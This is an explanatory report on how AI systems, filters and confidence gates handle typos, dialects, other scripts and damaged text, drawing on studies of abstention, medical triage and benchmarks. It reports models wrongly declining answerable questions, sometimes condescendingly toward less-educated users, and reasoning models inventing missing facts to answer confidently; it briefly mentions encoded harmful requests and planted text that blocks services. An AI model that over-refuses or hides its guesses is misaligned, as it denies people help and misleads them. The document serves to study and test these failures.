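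Kim and colleagues also checked whether the filters were just reacting to unfamiliar text. They added random typos to the standard prompts until an embedding model placed them as far from the originals as the dialect versions were. The typos didn't explain the increase in false alarms, so a developer who tests a filter only on random typos could miss a bias against dialects. But real speakers may use fewer dialect features in a prompt than GPT-5.4 did, which would make the difference smaller in practice.

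Part of the problem comes from the people who label training data, because classifiers learn their misreadings. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes research from 2019 in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew its probable dialect.

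The best-known evidence of detector bias against second-language writers concerns detectors of AI-written text, which flag text for being too predictable. People often assume that any detector based on perplexity must have the same bias. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors of AI-written text on 91 English-test essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of the Chinese students' essays as AI-written, compared with 5% of the American ones. The rate fell to 12% for the Chinese students' essays after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and rose to 57% for the American essays after ChatGPT simplified them.

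A gibberish filter flags text that is too unpredictable, so it should be less likely to flag essays like these. But second-language writing isn't always predictable. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, compared 450 essays by people learning Czech with 450 by native-speaking schoolchildren. The learners' essays had a typical perplexity of about 32, against 24 for the schoolchildren's. With the same model, Liang and colleagues' English essays showed the opposite pattern, with about 12 for the Chinese students and 20 for the Americans.

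Al Ali and colleagues attribute this to learners' small vocabulary, which makes their text more predictable, and their spelling and grammar mistakes, which make it less predictable. Mistakes had the larger effect in Czech, which has more complicated word endings. So, at least for writers like these, a gibberish filter is more likely to flag learners than native speakers in Czech, and less likely to in English. All four averages are far below the perplexity of optimised gibberish, which is usually above 1,000. A lenient filter on whole messages would therefore flag hardly anyone in either group, but a windowed filter could flag many more learners.

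### When the model knows the sender's background

A model can also decline more often because of how the prompt describes the sender. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) put short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, declined to choose an answer almost 11% of the time when the biography described a less-educated, non-native speaker of English, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In both cases, GPT-4 hardly ever declined and Llama 3 declined about 2% of the time.

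About 44% of Claude's refusals to people with little education contained condescending or mocking language, sometimes imitating broken English. Claude also declined questions about subjects such as anatomy, nuclear power and women's health from some less-educated users from Iran or Russia, but answered the same questions for others. The experiment stated each user's background outright in a biography, so it doesn't show that typos alone would have this effect. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that they could, because other research shows that models infer users' education from their writing.

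More recent models seem to decline much less. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four models in nine languages, with 400 answers per language. GPT-4o, also from 2024, declined 16 of 3,600 questions, 14 of them in Zulu or Swahili. GPT-5.4 declined two, o4-mini one and Gemini 3 Flash none. These results show that a model can answer medical questions in many languages and almost never decline. They do not directly test whether the earlier bias has gone, because the questions contained no biographies or deliberate damage and no Claude model took part. The main danger to users with unusual writing may now come from separate filters and confidence gates that developers add to such models.

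### How a confidence gate can widen a gap

A confidence gate that applies the same threshold to everyone doesn't benefit everyone equally. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, then made them abstain whenever confidence was low. Average accuracy improved on all five, but the groups with the lowest accuracy usually gained less than the others.

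On MultiNLI, where the classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the classifier answered only half of the inputs. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the classifier identified hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more.

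A gate stops right answers as well as wrong ones, so it improves a group's accuracy only if it stops a larger share of that group's wrong answers than of its right ones. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 messages from each of three groups. In it, the gate withholds every answer the model is unsure about.

| Messages from | Right and sure | Right but unsure | Wrong and unsure | Wrong but sure | Accuracy without gate | Accuracy with gate | Share answered |
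|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who make few typos | 500 | 340 | 140 | 20 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| People who make many typos | 240 | 380 | 280 | 100 | 62% | 71% | 34% |
| People whose dialect the model usually misreads | 100 | 280 | 380 | 240 | 38% | 29% | 34% |

For people who make few typos, the gate stops 88% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. For people who make many, it stops 74% of the wrong answers and 61% of the right ones. Accuracy improves for both groups, but the accuracy gap between them grows from 22 points to more than 25, and the second group gets far fewer answers than the first. For the dialect speakers, the gate stops 61% of the wrong answers and 74% of the right ones, so they get fewer answers and their accuracy falls.

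Jones and colleagues analyse this with the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. A gate removes the answers with margins near zero. If a group's margins form a bell curve centred above zero, a stricter gate raises accuracy because more of the confident answers are right than wrong, but it lowers accuracy if the curve is centred below zero. The worst groups in their experiments had an unusually large number of confident errors.

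They also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but distributed them without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group. The groups were defined by features such as negation words and gender, not typos or dialects, so the size of the effect on malformed text is unknown. But the same arithmetic applies to any group for which a model is often wrong and still confident. The experiments with typing errors showed that confidence can stay high when damaged text causes a model to misread the input.

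One of the X-ray experiments, on detecting fluid around the lung, shows who can end up in the worst group. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to rely on the tube. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, many of whom have not yet been diagnosed. Similarly, a system trained mainly on well-written messages may work worst for the people who have the most trouble getting help elsewhere.

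Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar warning about their own method, which guarantees few errors on unfamiliar inputs by rejecting many of them. Their example is commercial programs that classify faces by gender and are highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because most training photographs were of light-skinned people. A system could avoid those errors by rejecting dark-skinned faces, but they write that an unbalanced distribution of rejections "can also be harmful". They recommend collecting more varied training data, even at greater expense, or not using machine learning for the task at all.

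Ordinary evaluations can miss this kind of harm. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out that bias tests often remove unanswered questions before calculating a score, so a model can decline one group far more often without changing its score. The paper also says these tests miss differences in delays and routing.

A developer should report the share of messages answered, the error rate and the time to a useful answer for each group. Grouping messages by form is easier than grouping people by disability or ethnicity, which would require sensitive information that most services don't have and shouldn't guess. A developer can compare typed and scanned text, different scripts, or messages with many and few spelling errors without knowing anything else about the sender.

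### Patient messages in another script

Medical messages are a hard case because wrong answers and missing answers can both cause serious harm. A patient may stay at home after being wrongly told that a symptom is harmless, or after getting no answer.

*Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on real WhatsApp messages to a maternal health charity in India. Most senders were pregnant women, mothers or other carers. They wrote in English, Nepali and five Indian languages, and more than 80% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu messages were in Latin letters. The models had to label each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or lacking enough information to decide. The table gives average results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-80B on the non-English messages.

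| Message and script | Labelled emergency | Labelled non-emergency | Labelled insufficient information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, native script | 66.8% | 21.2% | 11.9% |
| Emergency, Latin letters | 65.4% | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Non-emergency, native script | 3.8% | 83.4% | 12.8% |
| Non-emergency, Latin letters | 7.4% | 67.4% | 25.2% |

Labeling a message as having insufficient information is a form of abstention. People without an emergency got this label about twice as often when they wrote in Latin letters. When one woman asked in Hindi what she should and shouldn't do in the eighth month of pregnancy, GPT-4o called the message too vague, but it accepted the English message "8month pregnancy tips" as a general question.

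The models recognised about two thirds of emergencies in either script. With Latin letters, they more often said they lacked information and less often said there was no emergency. This could make patients safer if the service then asks a question or passes the message to a nurse. If the service stops there, almost one in five people with an emergency gets no advice.

The people who used Latin letters may also have asked about different things. English messages about non-emergencies were labeled as having insufficient information 20% of the time, so unfamiliar spelling can't be the only cause of that label. To keep the content the same, Khullar and colleagues translated 453 other medical prompts into both scripts. Across five models, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms was still 5.4 points lower on average with Latin letters.

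Repairing the input removed most of the difference. When GPT-4o first converted the real messages from Latin letters to native script, Qwen3-80B's score rose from 70.5 to 78.0, almost the same as its 78.2 on messages that arrived in native script. GPT-4o's own score rose from 75.9 to 80.1. Translating the messages into English helped slightly less, perhaps because translation loses some medical detail. The models knew enough medicine to answer many of these messages, so declining them would have been a poor solution.

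### Typos and extra spaces in patient messages

Small errors can also change medical advice when the language and script are familiar. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took 208 messages about cancer treatment and general health and altered each in nine ways. Some changes added typos or extra spaces, to imitate writing by people with limited English or little experience of computers. Others changed the patient's gender or tone. Four models, including GPT-4, answered the messages. Llama-3-8B then recorded whether each answer, including its own, told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other medical resource.

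Models sometimes give different advice when asked the same question twice, so the researchers counted only the changes beyond that variation. Typos changed the advice about managing at home in an additional 7.0% of cases, and extra spaces did so in 6.4%. These figures include changes in both directions, although MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported the overall result as an increase in advice to manage at home.

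The changes that wrongly reduced care were less common but more worrying. In cases with a clinician's answer for comparison, extra spaces raised the rate of wrongly telling patients to manage at home by 3.1 percentage points, and the rate of wrongly not sending them to a clinician by 2.4. Typos raised the first rate by 1.8 points and the second by 1.1, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Extra spaces also led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. In a separate test with simulated patient-model conversations, extra spaces lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 points and typos by 6.5.

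Extra spaces did more damage than typos, even though a program can remove them without changing a word in an ordinary sentence. A service that declined messages with extra spaces would turn patients away because of an error that one line of code could fix.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same group, compared the advice that 36 medical students and four models gave after reading messages with changes of gender, style or format. The models' advice changed more than the students' when the patient's gender or style changed, but less when they read an AI-written summary of the case.

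*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten qualified physicians with five models on patient messages, changing only gender and tone. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original messages, at 91.7% against 90.5%, but its accuracy fell by 10.1 points when the researchers made the patient's language more colourful. On cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same after a change, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0. Selecting those cases guarantees that the physicians look consistent, but it also makes it less likely that the rewriting changed the medical condition described.

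In *The Medium is the Message*, altered messages tended to lead to too little care, but in *Sense and Sensitivity*, the models tended to recommend unnecessary care, and often did so more when the wording changed. A developer therefore can't correct for unusual writing just by making the advice more cautious. Neither of the later studies tested typos, and all three used models that were no longer among the best by late 2026, so developers would need to repeat the tests on the model they use.

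### A wrong answer, no answer or a question

MIT News quotes Gourabathina as saying that failing to recommend a necessary visit is much more harmful than recommending an unnecessary one. This makes a wrong answer very costly in some cases, but it doesn't make declining safe. Consider two messages from parents:

- "bby 5 wks old fevr 38.7 not feedin wel"
- "gave him 2 5ml paracetamol is that ok"

The first message has several spelling errors but only one sensible reading. A fever in a baby of that age needs urgent medical attention, and the system should say so at once. Declining because of the spelling could delay treatment, and asking the parent to rewrite the message would waste time because the answer wouldn't change.

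The second input has only ordinary characters and correct spellings, but it might mean 2.5 ml, two doses of 5 ml, or 25 ml. If the system assumes 2.5 ml and says this is fine, a child who has had ten times as much may not get treatment. If it replies only that it can't help, the parent doesn't learn that the amount is unclear or that it matters. A better reply would ask which of the three amounts the parent gave, and add that they should call a poisons helpline immediately if it was 25 ml or they aren't sure. The parent could then act without having to send another message.

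| Response | First message (fever) | Second message (dose) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer using the likeliest reading | Safe and fast | Dangerous if the guess is wrong |
| Decline without explanation | Delays urgent care | Leaves a possible overdose unexamined |
| Ask the parent to rewrite the message | Delays urgent care | May produce the same ambiguity |
| Ask about the unclear amount and give emergency advice | Unnecessary, as nothing important is unclear | Safest |

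Clarifying questions burden users even when nobody is in danger. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) argues that an unnecessary request for clarification has the same effect as a refusal, since the user doesn't get the service and has to do extra work. A model that asks dialect speakers to rephrase every other message treats them badly, even if it never formally declines.

Some people won't reply when a service asks them to clarify a message. Suppose 1,000 people with emergencies write in Latin letters, and the models label 194 of the messages as lacking information, as in the Indian study. If the service asks each of those 194 people a question and four out of five reply, about 39 still get no advice. Urgent warnings should therefore come with the question. For people who have trouble writing, the service can offer a choice of possible meanings, a voice message or a call from a nurse instead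 of asking them to retype the message.

### When the costs may be acceptable

In some settings, a system should still decline unusual text, even though some honest people will have to wait. The case for declining is strongest when a wrong reading would trigger an action that is hard to undo and nobody checks the result first. A program that pays scanned invoices overnight shouldn't guess whether an amount is 1,000 or 7,000. If it holds 300 of 10,000 invoices for a clerk to check in the morning, those suppliers wait a day. That delay is usually much less harmful than sending the wrong amount, so Chow's rule favors declining.

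Answering everyone also treats people unequally, because those with unusual writing get more of the wrong answers. For example, the decision model with a threshold set on American English answered nearly everything but missed its promised accuracy in most other locales. Jones and colleagues note that abstention suits medical and legal uses because human experts can take over. A dyslexic patient may well prefer a short wait for a nurse to an immediate answer based on a misread dose.

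This argument depends on someone handling the held messages soon. If the queue has too few staff, the harm shifts from wrong answers to delays, and the same people wait each time. Suppose a filter holds 2% of messages from most users but 30% from users who make many typos. If each message is held independently, then over ten messages an ordinary user has about an 18% chance of at least one delay, and a user who makes many typos has about a 97% chance. An emergency line can't justify a delay of even an hour, so it needs people who can respond immediately.

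A strict rule does the least damage when it covers only text that never needs unusual characters. No bank account number needs an invisible character or a Cyrillic letter, so a payment program can reject a number that contains one and ask for a new copy. It should still accept those characters in the payee's name and the message, where a Persian or Russian speaker may need them. The rule then protects the account number, where a hidden change could send money to the wrong person, and affects hardly anyone with an honest reason for unusual writing.

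Declining can also make an automated system less reliable. If odd text makes it stop, a third party can block the service for everyone by planting such text in the documents it reads. It is therefore safer for the system to skip the damaged passage, report the omission and continue with the rest, unless that passage could change what it should do.

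## Training and testing models to abstain on malformed input

A developer can train a model to recognise text that it can't read, rather than relying only on filters and thresholds around the model. Unlike a filter on characters, a trained model can take the meaning of the whole message into account. But what it learns depends on which examples the developer chooses and how they score its replies.

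### Fine-tuning on examples of declining

The simplest method is fine-tuning on examples in which the right reply is to decline. Wen and colleagues describe replacing a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and training the model on the result. In another version, the model gets a question with an empty or randomly chosen document and learns to reply that the question is unanswerable. One team argued that the ability to abstain doesn't depend on the task, but another found that it generalised poorly to new subjects and models.

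Fine-tuning can also make a model decline questions it could answer. In one experiment in the survey, training all of a model's parameters caused this problem and also made the model lose some of its general abilities. LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters, reduced both problems.

Preference training can help too. The developer gives the model pairs of replies to the same question and trains it to favour the better one, which is the answer if the model can answer the question and "I don't know" if it can't. This trains the model against both declining needlessly and guessing. But Wen and colleagues warn that the model can still decline too often if the pairs favour declining.

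### Charging for wrong answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and the developer scores them. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of scoring is a major reason models keep making things up. Of the ten popular language model tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

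They propose subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and giving 0 for "I don't know", where $t$ is the confidence at which the model should start to answer. If $p$ is the chance that the answer is wrong, as in Chow's rule, the expected score for answering is

$$
(1-p) - p\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{1-p-t}{1-t}.
$$

This is positive only if the chance of being right, $1-p$, is above $t$. A wrong answer should therefore lose 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

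Suppose a model receives 100 damaged questions. It can read 40 of them and gets 38 of those right. It can't read the other 60 but would guess 6 of them correctly. The table compares three ways it could behave.

| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 44 | 56 | 0 | 44 | −12 | −124 |
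| Declines what it can't read | 38 | 2 | 60 | 38 | 36 | 32 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, guessing gets the highest score. With either penalty, declining only the unreadable questions scores highest. But with a penalty of 3, a model that starts by answering everything gains 124 points by switching to declining everything, and only another 32 by learning to answer only the readable questions. Training might stall after the first improvement, which is easier, so the developer should also track how many readable questions the model declines.

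How developers score a model affects which safeguards they adopt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four frontier models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, but also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. But if each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses one, the average score rises from 0.43 to 0.52. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern.

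Most scoring schemes also give no credit for asking what the sender meant, which is often the best reply to damaged text. If the developer rewards every question, the model will ask about everything. A better method is to simulate a sender who replies with a clean copy, score the model's final answer, and subtract a small penalty for the extra turn. Suppose the penalty is 0.2, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and the model is right 98% of the time after the reply. Asking then has an expected score of 0.72, so the model should answer at once only if its chance of being right is above 93%.

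### Training a model to express doubt

A developer can also train the model to report its confidence and let ordinary code decide what to do. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, had a model state a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1 after each answer. The reward was $2c - c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, so the expected reward was

$$
(1-p)(2c-c^2) - p\,c^2 = 2c(1-p) - c^2.
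$$

The average score is highest when $c = 1-p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% gives an average score of 0.36, while stating 100% or 20% gives 0.20.

Training reduced the calibration error on factual questions from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers that the model gave with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers also widened, so the model hadn't just become less confident about everything.

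In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model to write a marker whenever it became unsure during its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned 0 with it. Using the marker therefore raised the expected score when the chance of being right was below about 57%. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%, so about two in five errors still had no warning. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but some of this gain may come from better formatting, because the share of responses with a proper final answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%.

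A marker could help with damaged text because it can appear where the model reads a doubtful number, and the system can then ask about that number. But Guo and colleagues used factual questions, not malformed ones, so a developer would need to add damaged questions to this training.

### Learning the look of the text instead of its meaning

Training a model to abstain on malformed text can teach it to decline questions it could otherwise answer. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 clean questions with answers and 1,000 garbled ones with the reply "I can't read this". The model can fit all 2,000 examples by declining whenever words break into unusual tokens. It will then also decline "Waht is the cpaital of Farnce?", which it could have answered before the training.

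This cue is easy to learn, but Yadav and colleagues showed with their detector that recognising damaged text is a poor predictor of whether the model can answer it.

To prevent this, the training data should contain readable and unreadable text with the same amount of damage. In these invented examples, ▯ stands for a character that a scanner couldn't recognise:

| Type | Message | Right response |
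|---|---|---|
| Clean and complete | A farmer has 16 eggs and sells 9. How many are left? | 7 |
| Damaged but readable | A far▯er has 16 e▯gs and se▯ls 9. How ma▯y are le▯t? | 7 |
| Damaged and unreadable | A farmer has ▯▯ eggs and sells ▯. How ma▯y are le▯t? | Ask for the two numbers |
| Clean but incomplete | A farmer has some eggs and sells 9. How many are left? | Ask how many eggs there were |

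Both damaged messages have lost five characters, so the amount of damage doesn't reveal the right response. The incomplete message stops the model from learning that clean text always has an answer. The model could still learn to ask whenever a digit is missing, so the data should include messages like "A farmer aged ▯▯ has 16 eggs and sells 9. How many are left?", where the missing number doesn't matter. The developer should also vary the kind of damage and match the pairs on perplexity and characters per token, because a model could pick up those differences too.

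To train a model to abstain, developers must decide which malformed messages count as readable. Because they know the original text, they can check whether filling the gaps differently would change the answer. The model should ask for clarification when it would. Otherwise, the text contains enough information, though the model may still fail to read it. Labelling all such failures "decline" would teach the model to avoid text that a person or a better model could read.

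Training a model to give the right answer to every malformed message that a person could read might encourage it to guess when it can't read the text itself. Wen and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning a model on facts it didn't already know similarly made it more likely to invent others. A reasonable compromise is to sample several of the model's answers to each message. If any are right, the developer trains the model to give the right answer. Otherwise, the developer trains it to ask for clarification and tests it on the message again as its reading improves.

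The invented results below show why the test needs the same four types of message as the training data. Each figure is the share of messages the model answers instead of asking or declining.

| Type | Should the model answer? | Model that learned the look of the text | Model that learned to judge readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and complete | Yes | 98% | 98% |
| Damaged but readable | Yes | 15% | 92% |
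| Damaged and unreadable | No | 4% | 6% |
| Clean but incomplete | No | 90% | 12% |

On a test with only clean, complete messages and unreadable ones, the first model would make the right choice 97% of the time and the second 96%. With equal numbers of all four message types, the first would be right 55% of the time and the second 93%.

### What tests of abstention show

Two large benchmarks build examples similarly, but remove or change information in clean text instead of damaging characters. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions. For some maths and science sets, they copied answerable problems and deleted everything before the final question. Other questions lacked a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about a drug dose that depends on it.

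Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training lowered the rate of correct abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models can recognise internally that a problem is unsolvable and still not decline to answer it.

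Rewarding only right answers probably makes models abstain less, as Kalai and colleagues' argument would predict. Kirichenko and colleagues tested another model after each stage of training and found that it abstained less after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Its abstention on questions with missing context had already dropped sharply during fine-tuning, possibly because the training data contained few such questions. System prompt instructions describing when to abstain raised the rate again without causing many more abstentions on questions the model should have answered.

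In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 models on answering questions from supplied documents. They started with questions that leading models answered well, then introduced flaws such as contradictions or missing facts. Each flaw came in slight, moderate and severe versions. A model should still answer if the flaw is slight and decline otherwise, so the benchmark detects both overcaution and overconfidence.

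With a single document, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, declined for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases where it should have declined. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best score was 47.4%, by DeepSeek-R1. Models had to choose the right reason from six, and got no credit for declining for the wrong one. But with several documents, the models also answered, on average, 57% of the questions for which a necessary fact was missing, and declined 46% of the ones they should have answered.

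With single documents, GPT-4o failed to decline only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it wrongly declined more than 60% of the answerable ones, so the first figure alone would be misleading. Models that made fewer errors of one kind tended to make more of the other. Preference training gave better results than fine-tuning alone for the OLMo family of open models, but it raised the score for correct declining by only 2.8 points on average. Giving Claude 4 Sonnet more room to reason changed its score by less than a point, so extra reasoning doesn't always reduce abstention.

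Most of the models in both benchmarks date from 2024 or 2025. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) provides more recent evidence. It tested five models on questions that left unclear who or what they were about. The models asked for clarification in about a third of cases and guessed in the rest. Wrong guesses were hedged no more often than other wrong answers, and the models hardly ever stated which person or thing they had assumed, so a user would have had little chance of noticing the misreading.

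LatticeFlow AI's *Malformed Inputs* tests systems on six kinds of messages: empty messages, text cut off in the middle, real questions surrounded by invisible characters and emoji, mixed languages, requests buried in pasted data, and random typing. A second model judges each reply. The system passes if it recovers what the user wanted, or asks for clarification when the message contains no request. In one example of a failure, the system responds to random typing by offering to cancel a booking and asking for the booking reference. The test separately counts messages that make the service crash or return an error, so developers can tell software faults from misreadings.

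This is close to what most users need, and a system can't pass by declining everything odd. However, LatticeFlow AI sells the platform that runs the test and gives no results for any model. The test also doesn't check whether answers are correct, so a system that recognises a question about a dose but misreads the amount could pass. None of the six categories covers disguised harmful requests, so a good score is little evidence of how a system handles them.

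### Developers' guidance and graded responses

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. It also added guidance on using earlier messages, memories and other context to work out what someone wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). For malformed text, these principles favour answering despite an obvious misspelling and using the conversation to interpret an unclear word.

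An August 2026 update had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). By that standard, a model that can't read part of a scan should tell the user which part. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the October version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice. OpenAI's earlier advice to state assumptions and ask questions when appropriate therefore probably still reflects its approach.

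Such principles don't set a threshold for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues point out that the December 2025 version ranked a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but didn't quantify the differences. A developer who builds a medical or payment service on one of these models still has to decide how large those differences should be.

A system can also send a risky request to a weaker model instead of answering in full or declining. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that did this for some requests. This can make sense for a borderline request in an unusual form, because a weaker model is likely to give a hostile sender less help while still giving an honest sender an answer.

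In the earlier example of an encoded question about poisonous gas from cleaning products, misuse adds about 2.4 to the expected penalty for answering, compared with a penalty of 1 for declining. If a weaker model's answer would enable only a fifth of the harm, misuse adds about 0.5. Suppose this model also has an 8% chance of answering wrongly, and a wrong answer has a penalty of 5. Errors then add 0.4, which brings the total to about 0.9, slightly less than the penalty for declining.

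Sending damaged but unsuspicious text to a weaker model is usually a mistake. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests, models with almost the same accuracy on clean text differed enormously in how well they read text with invisible characters. A scan that is hard to read should go to a stronger model, a repair program or a person. The system therefore needs separate estimates of whether it can read the message and whether the content is dangerous, because the two problems call for opposite routing. If it uses a single score for how strange the text looks, it could send a dyslexic writer's ordinary question to the weakest model, which is the one most likely to misread it.

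### A sound test for malformed text

A developer who wants to know whether a system handles malformed input well could test it as follows:

1. Choose kinds of damage that occur in real messages, such as typos, scanning errors, stray invisible characters and pasted code, and add the forms that attackers use.
2. For each kind, write harmless messages and harmful requests with the same length and amount of damage, and include clean versions of both. Some of the harmless messages should be readable and others should have lost necessary information.
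3. Record whether the system answers correctly, answers wrongly, asks a useful question, asks an unnecessary one, passes the message on, or declines. For harmful requests, record whether the reply gives real help.
4. Report coverage and selective risk together for each kind of damage.
5. Report the same figures, and the waiting times, for each group of users.

Comparing a model's responses to clean and malformed versions of the same request shows how much of a failure is due to the malformed input. If a model complies with a harmful request in plain English as often as in Base64, its main problem is its safety training. The encoding has concealed the harm if the model refuses the plain version but complies with the encoded one. Testers should also let attackers adapt to the system.

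Results should report clarifying questions separately from answers and refusals. Suppose a system receives 1,000 harmless damaged messages. It answers 700, of which 35 are wrong, asks for clarification on 200 and declines 100. Coverage is 70% and selective risk is 5%. If 160 of the 200 people reply and the system then answers 8 of them incorrectly, coverage rises to 86% with the same selective risk. *Wrong with Confidence* recommends scoring clarification separately for this reason. It also recommends checking whether the system states the interpretation its answer assumes.

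The test also needs enough messages of each kind. If a system wrongly declines about 1% of harmless messages, a developer needs around 1,500 harmless messages from each group to measure that rate to within half a percentage point. A system that helps with none of 300 harmful test requests could still help with as many as 1% of harmful requests, even if they are just like those in the test.

The developer should weight the results by how often each kind of request arrives in actual use. Suppose a new safeguard stops 20 more of every 100 harmful requests but wrongly declines 1 more of every 100 harmless ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, it stops 20 harmful requests for every harmless one it declines. But if only 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, it declines about 50 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops.
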